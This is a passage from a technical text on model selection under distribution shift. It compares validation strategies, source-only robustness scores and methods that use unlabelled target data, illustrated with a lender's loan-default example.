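Domains such as hospitals, cameras and bank branches differ in ways that distance on a map doesn't capture. In the DomainBed study, whose pooled and oracle results appeared earlier, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose hyperparameters for a model that will face a new domain:

- **Training-domain validation.** Choose on validation data pooled from all the source domains. This assumes that the new domain resembles the pooled old ones.
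- **Leave-one-domain-out.** Train on all source domains but one, validate on the one left out, and repeat for each domain. Choose the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrain on all the source domains. This assumes that old and new domains are draws from one population.
- **Test-domain validation.** Choose on labelled data from the new domain. This is the oracle.

The table gives the accuracy of standard training on the new domain, in per cent, averaged over the choice of that domain.

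| Collection | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digits with a spurious colour) | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST (digits at different angles) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home (office and household objects in four styles) | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
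| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation resembles the task more closely than pooled validation does, but it didn't beat pooled validation on any of the seven collections. On average it fell 5.1 points short of the oracle, compared with 1.9 for pooled validation. Most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, without which the shortfalls are 2.0 and 1.2 points.

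Colored MNIST has three domains, in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When the 90% domain is the target, leave-one-domain-out validation trains on one of the other two and validates on the other, where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. A model that learned to use colour scores far below chance there, while a model that learned nothing scores 50%. Selecting models this way therefore probably favoured settings that prevent learning. The case is extreme, but it shows that validating on a held-out domain can rule out a model for a reason that doesn't apply to the target.

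These networks date from 2020, and today's pretrained models would score higher. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) studied a different shift in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They trained more than 5,000 image models and tested them on new combinations of familiar attributes. A model might see small cubes and blue objects in training, for example, but never a small blue cube. Here too, more elaborate selection measures, designed for new combinations, did no better than choosing models on a random 10% of the training data.

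That result reflects the weakness of the alternatives more than the strength of ID validation. Almost every model had perfect accuracy on tests with only familiar combinations, so ID accuracy could hardly separate the candidates. Accuracy on new combinations varied widely with how closely they resembled the training data.

### Why held-out domains can choose badly

With few domains, the average over them is noisy. Suppose the lender has records from five regions and plans to enter a sixth. It holds out each region in turn, and its boosted trees beat its neural network by 2 points on average. The lead varies between regions with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the average lead has a standard error of $4/\sqrt5=1.8$ points. In the earlier example with 2,000 pooled validation loans, the standard error was 0.7 points.

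The sixth region will also have its own deviation from the average. Treating the standard deviation as known and assuming no prior view of the gap, the probability that the trees win there is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{4^2+1.8^2}}\right)\approx0.68$$

With 50 regions instead of five and the same average lead, the probability would rise only to 0.69. Extra regions help much more if the lender will use one model in many new places. The probability that the trees do better on average across all such regions is 0.87 with five regions and over 0.99 with 50. The wildlife camera dataset iWildCam is close to this situation, with 243 cameras for training and another 32 for validation.

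Leaving out a domain also changes the training set. A benchmark with four domains has three sources for each target, and leave-one-domain-out validation trains on only two of them. Settings that work best with two domains, such as strong regularisation, may not work best with three.

Even a precise average may describe the wrong kind of change. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a collection of time-series tasks with different types of domain, includes two that involve classifying sleep stages from brain recordings. Accuracy fell from 72.5% on ID data to 67.3% on an unseen age group in one task, and from 75.1% to 62.8% on an unseen recording machine in the other. The data sets differ, so the two drops aren't strictly comparable. But a hospital about to replace its machines would learn little from holding out age groups, however many it had.

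Before deciding what to hold out, the lender should therefore ask how the sixth region will differ from the first five. If it is rural and four of the old ones are cities, the result from the one rural region may be more relevant than the average of all five, though it is also the noisiest. If nobody knows how the new region will differ, the DomainBed results favour pooled validation.

### Region and time together

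A model can also face a change of place and period at once. In the FMoW satellite image dataset, all world regions appear in training, but only 1,582 of the 76,863 training images (2%) show Africa, compared with 12% of the test images. Koh and colleagues measured accuracy in each region and period after standard training.

| Images | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst region |
|---|---|---|
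| Before 2013, held out from training | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| 2013 to 2015 | 59.5% | 48.9% |
| 2016 onwards | 53.0% | 32.3% |

Accuracy in the worst region fell by 26 points over time, which is visible only when the results are split by both region and time. Average accuracy fell by just 6.7 points, and on the old images the worst region was almost as accurate as the average. From 2016 onwards the worst region was Africa, while accuracy elsewhere was between 55% and 60%. The small number of African training images can't fully explain this, because accuracy on African images from before 2013 was not low. Something about the later images must also have changed.

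In the middle period, worst-region accuracy fell to 48.9% while average accuracy barely changed. An analyst choosing a model at the end of 2015 could have seen this warning sign by validating the model on the latest images, region by region.

The same scores are less useful for choosing among close candidates. Koh and colleagues also tested three training methods designed for shifts between domains. Standard training had the best worst-region accuracy in both the middle period (48.9%, against 46.5% to 47.5% for the other methods) and the test period (32.3%, against 30.0% to 31.7%). It also had the best average accuracy on ID validation data, so all of these rules would have picked it, with no regret. But the middle period has only 803 African images. If two models' predictions differ on a fifth of them, the measured gap has a standard error of 1.6 points, almost as large as most of the gaps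 between these methods.

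## Scoring models from source data alone, beyond accuracy

When candidate models have almost the same ID accuracy, choosing between them depends mostly on how far each one deviates from the accuracy line. Researchers have looked for properties of a trained model that predict this deviation and can be measured on source data. A score based on such a property is useful only if it provides information that validation accuracy doesn't.

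### Flatness and calibration

A trained model is in a flat region of the loss if small changes to its parameters barely raise the loss, and in a sharp region if they raise it a lot. Researchers hoped that models in flat regions would also tolerate changes in the data. One difficulty is that the same model can look flat or sharp depending on how its parameters express it. For example, a model that predicts $w_1w_2x$ makes the same predictions with $w_1=w_2=1$ as with $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$. Adding 0.1 to $w_2$ changes the product from 1 to 1.1 in the first case and from 1 to 2 in the second, so the second version looks much sharper.

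*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared flatness with other scores on 48 models trained on PACS, a collection of images in four styles. The rank correlation with accuracy on an unseen style was 0.14 for sharpness, 0.44 for a related measure from PAC-Bayes theory, and 0.73 for source validation accuracy. The three scores ranked in the same order on Office-Home and DomainNet.

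Calibration is another old proxy. A model is calibrated if it is right on 90% of the cases it gives a 90% probability. In Mahbub and Biswas's chest X-ray experiments, calibration error on the source collection had an average rank correlation of only 0.24 with AUROC on four outside collections.

Checking calibration separately in each source domain can expose a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose the lender's model B, which uses the broker channel, assigns 90% confidence to every prediction. The channel matches the outcome 95% of the time in one region and 85% in another, so B is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second. Model A, which uses the debt ratio, is right 80% of the time in both regions and can be calibrated in both. The check favours A even though B is more accurate in both regions. It works only because the relationship between the spurious feature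 and the outcome already varies between source domains. If the channel matched the outcome 90% of the time in every region, B would also pass.

### Stable outputs on paired inputs

STAMP, the score that Mahbub and Biswas propose, compares a model's outputs on pairs of source inputs. Some pairs are related, such as two consecutive X-rays of the same patient, and others are random. With $N$ pairs of each kind,

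$$\text{SV}=\frac1N\sum_{\text{related}}\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2,\qquad \text{AV}=\frac1N\sum_{\text{random}}\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2,\qquad \text{STAMP}=1-\frac{\text{SV}}{\text{AV}}$$

A fine-tuned ResNet-18 had an SV of 0.00500 and an AV of 0.02238, which gives a score of about 0.78. A higher score means the outputs change little between related inputs compared with random ones.

If related pairs are independent draws from the same class, SV estimates twice the within-class variance of the outputs, and AV estimates twice their total variance. STAMP then estimates the share of output variance that lies between classes, which statisticians call the correlation ratio.

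The choice of pairs matters a lot. Suppose the lender's models A and B output 1 for default and 0 for repayment, so the squared distance between two predictions is 1 when they differ. Each model gives different predictions for half of random loan pairs, so AV is 0.5 for both. Suppose also that the debt ratio stays on the same side of the cut-off in 95% of repeat applications, while borrowers use the same channel in only 60%.

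| Related pairs | SV of A | STAMP of A | SV of B | STAMP of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two loans with the same outcome | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Two applications by the same borrower | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With pairs of loans that had the same outcome, a model with accuracy $a$ scores $(2a-1)^2$, so the score adds nothing to accuracy. With pairs of loans from the same borrower, the stable model A scores higher than B. But if borrowers always returned to the same broker, B would score 1 and again rank above A. Whoever picks the pairs assumes something about what will stay stable, and the source data can't confirm that assumption.

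Mahbub and Biswas also derive an approximate bound on target error:

$$\bar e\;\approx\;4\,\frac{1-\text{STAMP}}{\text{STAMP}}+\frac{2Ld}{\bar\gamma}$$

Here $L$ bounds how fast the outputs change with the inputs, $d$ bounds the distance between source and target inputs, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin between classes in the model's outputs. The derivation assumes covariate shift. It also assumes that the directions that separate the classes in the source still separate them in the target, and that error rises with the spread within classes and falls with the margin.

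The first term is below 1 only if STAMP is above 0.8. Three of the 44 X-ray models score above that, and the best, at 0.805, has a first term of 0.97. The bound therefore allows an error of at least 97% for every model. It gives a reason to expect higher-scoring models to do better, provided the second term doesn't reverse the order, but it is useless as an estimate of their error. The result on the correlation ratio doesn't cover the X-ray pairs, because two images of one patient are not independent draws.

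### What STAMP adds to source performance

The table compares STAMP with source AUROC for the same 44 X-ray models and four outside collections. RSNA is the collection with labels only for pneumonia. The last column gives STAMP's rank correlation with the residuals, which are each model's deviation from the line relating source and target AUROC.

| Collection | Source AUROC, rank correlation | STAMP, rank correlation | Source AUROC, correlation on the probit scale | STAMP, correlation on the probit scale | STAMP and residuals |
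|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr | 0.861 | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.752 | 0.411 |
| CheXpert | 0.869 | 0.851 | 0.785 | 0.708 | 0.511 |
| MIMIC | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.832 | 0.760 | 0.455 |
| RSNA | 0.291 | 0.311 | – | – | – |

Used in place of source AUROC, STAMP did slightly worse on the first three collections, though the differences on the probit scale could be due to chance. On RSNA, computing STAMP from the pneumonia output alone raised its rank correlation to 0.663, but comparing this with source AUROC is unfair because source AUROC was still averaged over 14 findings.

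The residuals are better evidence that STAMP is useful. With source AUROC held fixed, STAMP's rank correlation with AUROC on VinDr was 0.545. The published correlations imply a partial correlation of roughly 0.57 for source AUROC with STAMP held fixed. Each measure therefore adds about as much to the other, which supports using both. The size of the effect is uncertain because an appendix to the paper gives residual correlations of 0.662 to 0.750 on the same three collections.

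Fully fine-tuned models mostly scored above frozen networks with a small trained layer on top, but this difference doesn't explain the whole result, because the rank correlation was still 0.820 among the 31 fine-tuned models. Mahbub and Biswas don't report regret, and some errors occurred near the top of the list, where they matter most. DeiT-Base had the fourth-highest score but ranked about 24th on VinDr, and two other models in the top nine were also misplaced by at least 20 places. DeiT-Base and one of those two had very confident outputs, which an analyst could notice beforehand.

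The results on photographs are stronger. In a test of 27 ImageNet classifiers, each related pair was two images of the same class. Before scoring, the researchers divided each model's raw outputs by a constant, fitted on other source images, to make confidence comparable between models. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on five shifted test sets was between 0.905 and 0.984, and between 0.662 and 0.949 with ImageNet accuracy held fixed. Unlike in the lender's example, the score here is not a function of accuracy alone, because the models output probabilities over 1,000 classes.

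One of the five, Dollar Street, is a spatial shift. It consists of photographs of household objects from homes in different world regions and at different income levels. STAMP had a rank correlation of 0.940 there, compared with 0.902 for ImageNet accuracy. Its correlation was lower for low-income homes (0.777) than for high-income ones (0.873).

None of these experiments tests a model on later data. The word "temporal" in STAMP's full name refers to the gap between a patient's X-rays. The score takes about 12 seconds per model to compute, but it needs pairs of related observations. If a data set has no repeated observations, each image can be paired with a rotated copy of itself. That version had an average rank correlation of 0.709 across the four X-ray collections, compared with 0.715 for STAMP, although it covered only 31 of the 44 models.

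### The shape of the learned features

TopoGeoScore, from Hazratian and colleagues, uses a network's internal features instead of its outputs. For each checkpoint, they take 100 source validation examples per class and record the activations of the last hidden layer. Within each class, they link two examples if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours, with heavier links between closer examples. They then compute three signals on each class's graph and average them over the classes:

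- **Torsion** is the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that encodes the links. Redundant links tend to raise it. Three points in a chain with equal links have a torsion of $\ln 2=0.69$, and linking the two ends raises it to $\ln 2.25=0.81$. Lower is better.
- **Curvature** compares the neighbourhoods of two linked points. It is $1-W/D$, where $D$ is the distance between the points and $W$ is the average distance needed to turn one point's neighbourhood into the other's. Higher is better.
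- **Topological defect** combines measures of loops and disconnected fragments. Lower is better.

The final score is a weighted sum of these signals and two terms for disagreement between torsion and curvature. The weights can't be negative, and the method selects the checkpoint with the lowest score. It standardises each signal across the candidates, so adding a candidate can change the scores of all the others.

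To learn the weights without target data, Hazratian and colleagues alter the features in two ways. Rotating them, adding mild noise or resampling the examples gives a version $G^+$ that keeps the class structure roughly intact. Shuffling the labels or the features gives a version $G^-$ that breaks it. The weights minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s(G)-s(G^+))^2\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\;m+s(G)-s(G^-))\bigr]+\mu\lVert w\rVert^2$$

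The first term penalises changes in the score $s$ when the structure is intact, and the second penalises a broken version that doesn't score at least $m$ worse. This training uses no accuracies, so the link between intact class structure and robustness remains an assumption. The training also seems to matter little. Without the second term, the scores became almost identical, but their rank correlation with accuracy on corrupted images changed only from −0.641 to −0.634.

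The main test used 21 checkpoints from one ResNet-18 training run on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, the rank correlation between score and accuracy was −0.945, and picking the checkpoint with the lowest score gave zero regret. Torsion alone had a correlation of −0.913 and also gave zero regret. On corrupted images, regret ranged from 0 at the mildest severity to 0.42 points at the worst, the same as for torsion alone.

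These tables have no row for the default rule of choosing by ID accuracy, which would probably have done well too. Accuracy normally rises during a training run, and on CIFAR-10.2, a similar test set, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy almost perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that TopoGeoScore can find a good checkpoint, but not that it improves on the default rule.

When one of the paper's ablations removes the first term of the objective, the apparent regret of 22 points is probably the difference between a single checkpoint's accuracy on easier and harder images. The comparison pools 21 checkpoints at five severities. The selected checkpoint's accuracy, 70.546%, is exactly what the full score's choice achieves at the worst severity, and the best accuracy in the comparison, 92.536%, is what that same checkpoint achieves at the mildest.

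The most relevant test for choosing a model for future data uses OGBN-Arxiv, a citation network. The model predicts each paper's subject, and the test papers come from later years than the training papers. Hazratian and colleagues trained a model with two seeds and saved 21 checkpoints from each run. They reported correlations for individual signals but not for the combined score.

| Signal | Rank correlation with later accuracy | With training epoch and validation accuracy held fixed |
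|---|---|---|
| Connected fragments | 0.96 | −0.29 |
| Loops | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Determinant of a matrix that describes cycles | −0.55 | −0.40 |
| Heat trace, a summary of the Laplacian's eigenvalues | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The signals and later accuracy both changed steadily during training, which produced the high raw correlations. After the controls, the remaining correlations were weak, and one changed sign. Hazratian and colleagues call this experiment provisional and don't report regret for it. The experiment doesn't show that the score would pick a better checkpoint for later papers than validation accuracy would.

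Two smaller tests also show that such signals can closely follow ID accuracy. Among five ImageNet models, the best single signals had a rank correlation of 0.90 with both ID accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. Among five language models, many signals tracked accuracy more closely on MNLI than on HANS, a set of sentences designed so that word-overlap shortcuts fail.

### Circuits compared across source domains

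The Circuit Alignment Score of Banerjee and colleagues compares how a network computes its predictions in different domains. A circuit is the small part of the network used to predict a given class. To find one, Banerjee and colleagues freeze a pretrained network, add small trainable layers, and train those layers and a classifier on the source domains. They then set each unit in the added layers to zero and measure how far the score for the correct class falls. The units with the largest effects become the circuit's nodes. To find the links between nodes, they set one node to zero and measure the change in the next layer's nodes.

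Each class gets one circuit in each domain. A graph kernel, which counts small patterns that two graphs share, gives a similarity $S_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for class $i$'s circuit in one domain and class $j$'s in another. With $c$ classes,

$$\text{CAS}=\frac1c\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}S_{ij}$$

Suppose a network's circuits for dogs in photographs and in cartoons have a similarity of 0.8, and its circuits for horses have a similarity of 0.7. Between a dog circuit in one style and a horse circuit in the other, the similarities are 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the average same-class similarity minus the average different-class similarity, $0.75-0.25=0.5$. It falls if the network recognises dogs differently in the two styles, or if its circuit for dogs in one style resembles its circuit for horses in the other.

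The theory averages this score over domains drawn at random from a population that includes the target. The experiments calculate it from labelled source domains only. When sketches are the target, for example, the calculation compares photographs, paintings and cartoons two at a time. The score therefore needs no target data, as claimed, but it does need at least two labelled source domains. With only one, the rank correlation with OOD accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. The lender could compute the score between regions or years, but not on pooled loans.

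Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with $M$ sampled domains, the probability of putting two models in the wrong order is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the true average gap between the models' scores, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across domains. With three domains and $\sigma=m$, the bound is one third. If $\sigma$ is twice $m$, the bound is above 1 and gives no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the domains are independent draws from the target's population, the same assumption that justifies holding out one domain at a time.

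Ranking models correctly by average CAS may not rank them correctly by OOD accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the two rankings agree. They argue that a model with perfect accuracy in every domain must preserve its circuits, but real candidates are not perfect. They then check the assumption on trained models.

On PACS, the rank correlation between the score and OOD accuracy averaged 0.88 over the four target styles, ranging from 0.83 for sketches to 0.93 for cartoons. The reported averages were 0.82 on Office-Home and 0.79 on DomainNet. The corresponding average correlations for source validation accuracy were 0.73, 0.68 and 0.62. The 48 models came from four architectures, four training objectives and three regularisation settings. The score also ranked architectures well within a single training objective, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, so differences between objectives don't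 explain the whole result.

Extraction noise is not the main problem either. On PACS, circuits from different samples of one domain had an average dissimilarity of 0.096, compared with 0.501 for circuits from different domains. There are other reasons for caution:

- **The settings depend on target results.** The correlation peaked with 30 retained units per layer on PACS, 60 on Office-Home and 164 on DomainNet, and the reported averages use those values. With 20 to 40 units, the correlation on DomainNet was only 0.65 to 0.70, not far above validation accuracy's 0.62. An analyst without target labels wouldn't know which number to use.
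- **The source of the OOD accuracies is unclear.** The paper describes testing each model on the held-out domain, but a footnote attributes the accuracies to the DomainBed repository. If the footnote is right, the accuracies may come from different training runs than the circuits.
- **The pool is unusual.** Models trained with IRM, a method that looks for patterns that hold across domains, clearly beat standard training. On Wild-Time, none of the alternatives consistently did so.

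The paper reports that the best model for cartoons ranked in the top five by CAS and in the top seven by source validation accuracy. Neither score seems to have ranked it first, and the paper doesn't give the regret of the top choice.

*Inside-Out* (2026), by Peng and colleagues, also uses circuits, specifically the dependencies between the layers of a vision transformer. Mahbub and Biswas cite an average rank correlation of 0.766 for its score across PACS, Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita. They classify the score as needing no target data, but Banerjee and colleagues list it as needing unlabelled target images. In their comparison, it has a correlation of 0.89 on PACS, close to the 0.91 that CAS reached on vision transformers.

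### Predicting behaviour when every candidate is accurate

The most direct way to control for ID accuracy is to compare candidates that all have nearly perfect scores. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets, and all reached at least 99% ID accuracy. In the training data, valid strings were properly nested and had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while invalid strings had unequal numbers. A model could therefore learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting.

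The two rules gave different answers on the OOD strings. For example, "())(" has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't properly nested. About 24% of the models accepted every such string, as the counting rule requires, and about 10% rejected at least nine in ten of them.

Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow from its attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that decide how much each position in the input contributes. On ID strings, some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the wrongly nested strings. Only 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head, so the test missed the rest. In another task, where 79 models turned statements into questions, a similar pattern had a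 precision of 76% and a recall of 85%.

The heads didn't always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers made all attention uniform, models with one type of head got worse at rejecting wrongly nested strings, but models with another type got better. An analyst can still use such a pattern to choose a model if it reliably predicts behaviour, whether or not it causes that behaviour.

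Knowing what to look for is harder. Li and colleagues designed both tasks, so they knew the competing rules and could guess what trace each would leave. A lender might suspect that a model relies on the broker channel, but it has no complete list of the rules that fit its old loans.

### Comparing the evidence

| Score | Candidates | Comparison with ID performance | Regret | Real change of time or place |
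|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP, X-rays | 44 models of mixed design | Slightly worse alone, but adds information | Not reported | Other hospitals |
| STAMP, photographs | 27 ImageNet classifiers | Adds information on all five shifts | Not reported | Homes in other regions |
| TopoGeoScore | 21 checkpoints of one run | None for the combined score | 0 to 0.4 points | Later papers, for single signals only |
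| Circuit Alignment Score | 48 models, four training objectives | Higher correlation, but no control for ID accuracy | Not reported; best model in the top five | None; the domains are mostly image styles |
| Attention patterns | 180 small Transformers | All candidates nearly perfect on ID data | Not reported | None; synthetic strings |

STAMP has the best evidence for use across places, but no score has good evidence for use across time. The evidence in each row comes from the paper that proposed the method, whose authors chose the candidates, settings and comparisons. None of these experiments used tabular data like the lender's.

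If the lender uses such a score at all, it is safest as a tiebreaker. In the earlier example, two candidates have equal ID accuracy, and their deviations from the line have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a score has a correlation of $r$ with those deviations and both follow a bell curve, the candidate with the higher score is the better one with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(r)/\pi$.

| Correlation with the deviations | Probability of picking the better model | Expected regret |
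|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.1 points |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 points |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.3 points |

STAMP's residual correlations on the X-rays were around 0.4 to 0.5, which would cut the expected regret roughly in half. At a correlation of 0.5, a candidate whose score is one standard deviation higher should gain about 1 point on the target. If the line has a slope of 1, a 1-point lead in ID accuracy predicts the same gain, so a large lead in ID accuracy should usually outweigh the score.

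The lender can't assume a correlation of 0.5 for its own models. A score that predicts deviations between hospitals may not predict them between one year's loans and the next. Similarly, the deviations that Boglioni and colleagues measured in language models didn't reliably carry over from one test set to another.

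## What unlabelled data from the new distribution add

By the end of January, the lender has several thousand new applications but no outcomes for them. A lender that has just opened in a new region is in the same position, as is a hospital with scans from a new machine but no diagnoses. Their analysts can see how the inputs have changed and reconsider a choice they made from source data. The methods below need these new inputs, so they can't help on 31 December. If the model will run until the following December, the January applications still leave most of the target unseen.

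Unlabelled inputs alone can't settle which of two models is better, so each method adds an assumption about how the labels behave.

### Weighting old examples to resemble new ones

*SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for physical simulations, chooses models by the weighted source error described earlier, which assumes covariate shift. The weight is the density ratio $P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, and the method has two steps:

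1. Estimate the ratio from source and target inputs. One way is to train a classifier to tell them apart. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives an old application an 80% chance of being new, that application's weight is 80/20, or 4.
2. Multiply each validation example's loss by its weight, average the results, and pick the candidate with the lowest average.

A few large weights can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the lender has 1,000 validation loans, only ten of them to self-employed borrowers, and half of the applicants in its new region are self-employed. Each of those ten loans gets a weight of 50, and each of the other 990 gets a weight of about 0.5. A model that is right on 90% of the 990 and on eight of the ten has an estimated accuracy of 85%. One more mistake among the ten would lower the estimate to 80%, while one more among the 990 would lower it by 0.05 points.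 The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 40 loans. Even if the lender knows the weights exactly, the estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, compared with 1 point for ordinary validation accuracy.

Deep embedded validation, a method from 2019, is designed to reduce this variance. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kaichao You and colleagues (2026) use the network's learned features to compute the weights and add a control variate, a correction based on a quantity whose true average is known. For example, the weights have a true average of 1, so a sample whose weights average 1.2 probably contains too many self-employed borrowers. The correction can adjust for that excess, but it can't make up for having only about ten such loans to learn from.

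### Correcting for refused applications

The lender's old data have another gap, because it sees outcomes only for the loans it granted. The estimator that Ulichney and Coston propose corrects for both problems:

$$\hat\psi=\frac1{n_T}\sum_{\text{target}}\hat\mu(x)+\frac1{n_S}\sum_{\text{granted loans}}\frac{\hat w(x)}{\hat\pi(x)}\bigl(L-\hat\mu(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat\mu(x)$ is the estimate of the model's loss on applicants of type $x$, $L$ is its actual loss on an old loan, $\hat w$ is the density ratio, and $\hat\pi$ is the probability that the lender granted such a loan. The count $n_S$ includes refused applications. The first term averages the estimated loss over the new applicants. The second uses old loans to correct errors in that estimate. If a type of applicant is twice as common among the new applicants as among the old ones, and the lender granted half of that type's old applications,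 each of the resulting loans counts four times in the correction.

Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator on intensive-care records. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. Their estimator had the smallest bias at all three. At two of them, however, a method that corrected only one of the two problems had about the same total error, and at the third, the total error estimates were too uncertain to rank the methods.

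In further simulations, every estimator tested became more biased as $P(y\mid x)$ changed. Bias also increased when an unrecorded factor affected both who received a label and the outcome. For the lender, this factor could be a loan officer's impression of the applicant. And if the lender has always refused a certain type of applicant, it has no old loans to such applicants to reweight.

### Labels from a second model

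Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, also assume covariate shift but avoid estimating density ratios:

1. Split the labelled source data at random into two halves.
2. Train the candidates on the first half.
3. Train a separate model, the imputer, on the second half.
4. Use the imputer to give every target input a probability for each class. These probabilities are the pseudo-labels.
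5. Pick the candidate with the lowest loss against the pseudo-labels.

The imputer learns from the same kind of data as the candidates, so its labels will contain errors too. Weill and Wang prove that some of these errors do little harm. With $m$ candidates and $n$ target inputs, and leaving out constants and a smaller term, the chosen model's excess loss on those inputs is at most about

$$\min_j \mathcal R(f_j)+\frac{\tilde\sigma^2\log^2 m}{n}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n B_i^2$$

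The first term is the excess loss of the best candidate. The second comes from the imputer's random errors, of size $\tilde\sigma$, and shrinks as target inputs accumulate. The third is the average squared bias $B_i$ of the imputer, which more inputs don't reduce. The imputer should therefore be more flexible than a model meant for prediction, with noisier but less biased outputs. Weill and Wang give it the weakest regularisation among the candidates' settings. In a simulation, weak regularisation cut the chosen model's excess loss about tenfold compared with a more conventional setting. *Pseudo-Label Validation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (ICML 2026) also concludes that the bias of the pseudo-labels matters more than their variance.

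Weill and Wang compared selection rules on a data set of 900 raisins of two varieties. They split the data by one measurement to guarantee covariate shift, and repeated the test with 100 random seeds.

| Selection rule | Log loss on the target | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 0.502 | 0.129 |
| Importance weighting, two versions | 0.478 and 0.469 | 0.105 and 0.096 |
| Pseudo-labels | 0.428 | 0.055 |
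| Oracle | 0.373 | 0 |

Pseudo-labels removed more than half of the default rule's regret, and importance weighting removed about a fifth to a quarter. The method was then tested on Camelyon17, where the covariate shift assumption is doubtful and the theory doesn't apply. The task was deciding when to stop fine-tuning a large image model for use at a new hospital. In three runs, source validation picked epochs 8, 18 and 21, while the best epochs were 1, 5 and 2. Pseudo-labels picked 1, 2 and 13, and reduced the average regret in log loss from 1.66 to 0.39. This fits the trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy that Teney and colleagues found across epochs on the same data set. But log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the difference in accuracy could be much smaller.

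*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead assigns pseudo-labels to whole groups of target images, grouped by the probability a candidate gives them. For each group, it trains two small classifiers, one with all the group's images labelled negative and the other with them all labelled positive, adding source images of the opposite class each time. It then tests both on held-out source data. If one does much better, the label used to train it is probably right for the group, and the candidate has probably separated those images well. The candidate's score summarises these differences over all groups. Because the method relies on source labels to judge which pseudo-label is right, it too can fail if similar images have different labels in the target data.

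### Confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, uses only the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on eight of ten validation loans.

| | Confidence in each prediction, in per cent | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loans | 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 72, 65, 55 | 83.0 |
| New applications | 98, 94, 91, 86, 78, 74, 69, 66, 60, 52 | 76.8 |

1. Choose a threshold that leaves the same share of validation loans below it as the model gets wrong. Here that is two in ten, so 70% works. It doesn't matter which two loans the model got wrong.
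2. Count the new applications above the threshold. Six of the ten are, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

Difference of confidences subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. Confidence fell by 6.2 points, so the estimate drops from 80% to 73.8%. This method assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does, whereas ATC assumes that the share of examples above its threshold still matches the accuracy.

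Garg and colleagues calibrated their models on source data and measured the average error of each method's estimates. On FMoW, the average error was 2.7 points for the version of ATC that uses entropy to measure confidence, 4.5 for difference of confidences and 4.3 for a form of importance weighting. When the target contained subgroups absent from training, such as new kinds of animal within a familiar class, ATC's average error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the data set, and the other methods did worse. Each test kept the model fixed and varied the target data, so the results don't show how well ATC ranks candidate models on a single target.

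"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" studies average thresholded confidence (ATC) in a simple case with a stable feature and a spurious one. ATC's estimates stay accurate there if only the spurious feature's relation to the label changes. If the stable feature's range narrows in the target distribution, ATC overestimates accuracy.

The suitability filter, which Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a model's outputs, such as its confidence, to decide whether the model is still accurate enough on new data. It learns from labelled data how these outputs relate to the chance that a prediction is correct, and averages that chance separately over old test data and new data. A statistical test checks whether the estimated drop in accuracy stays within a margin the user sets in advance. The lender could use the filter to check whether its current model is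 still acceptable in January, but not to rank the alternatives.

### Agreement between models

Baek and colleagues found that when neural networks' OOD accuracies lie on a line against their ID accuracies, the rates at which pairs of networks agree usually lie on almost the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so an analyst can measure it on target inputs and estimate the accuracy line:

1. For every pair of candidates, compute the share of ID inputs and the share of target inputs on which they make the same prediction.
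2. Convert the shares to the probit scale and fit a line.
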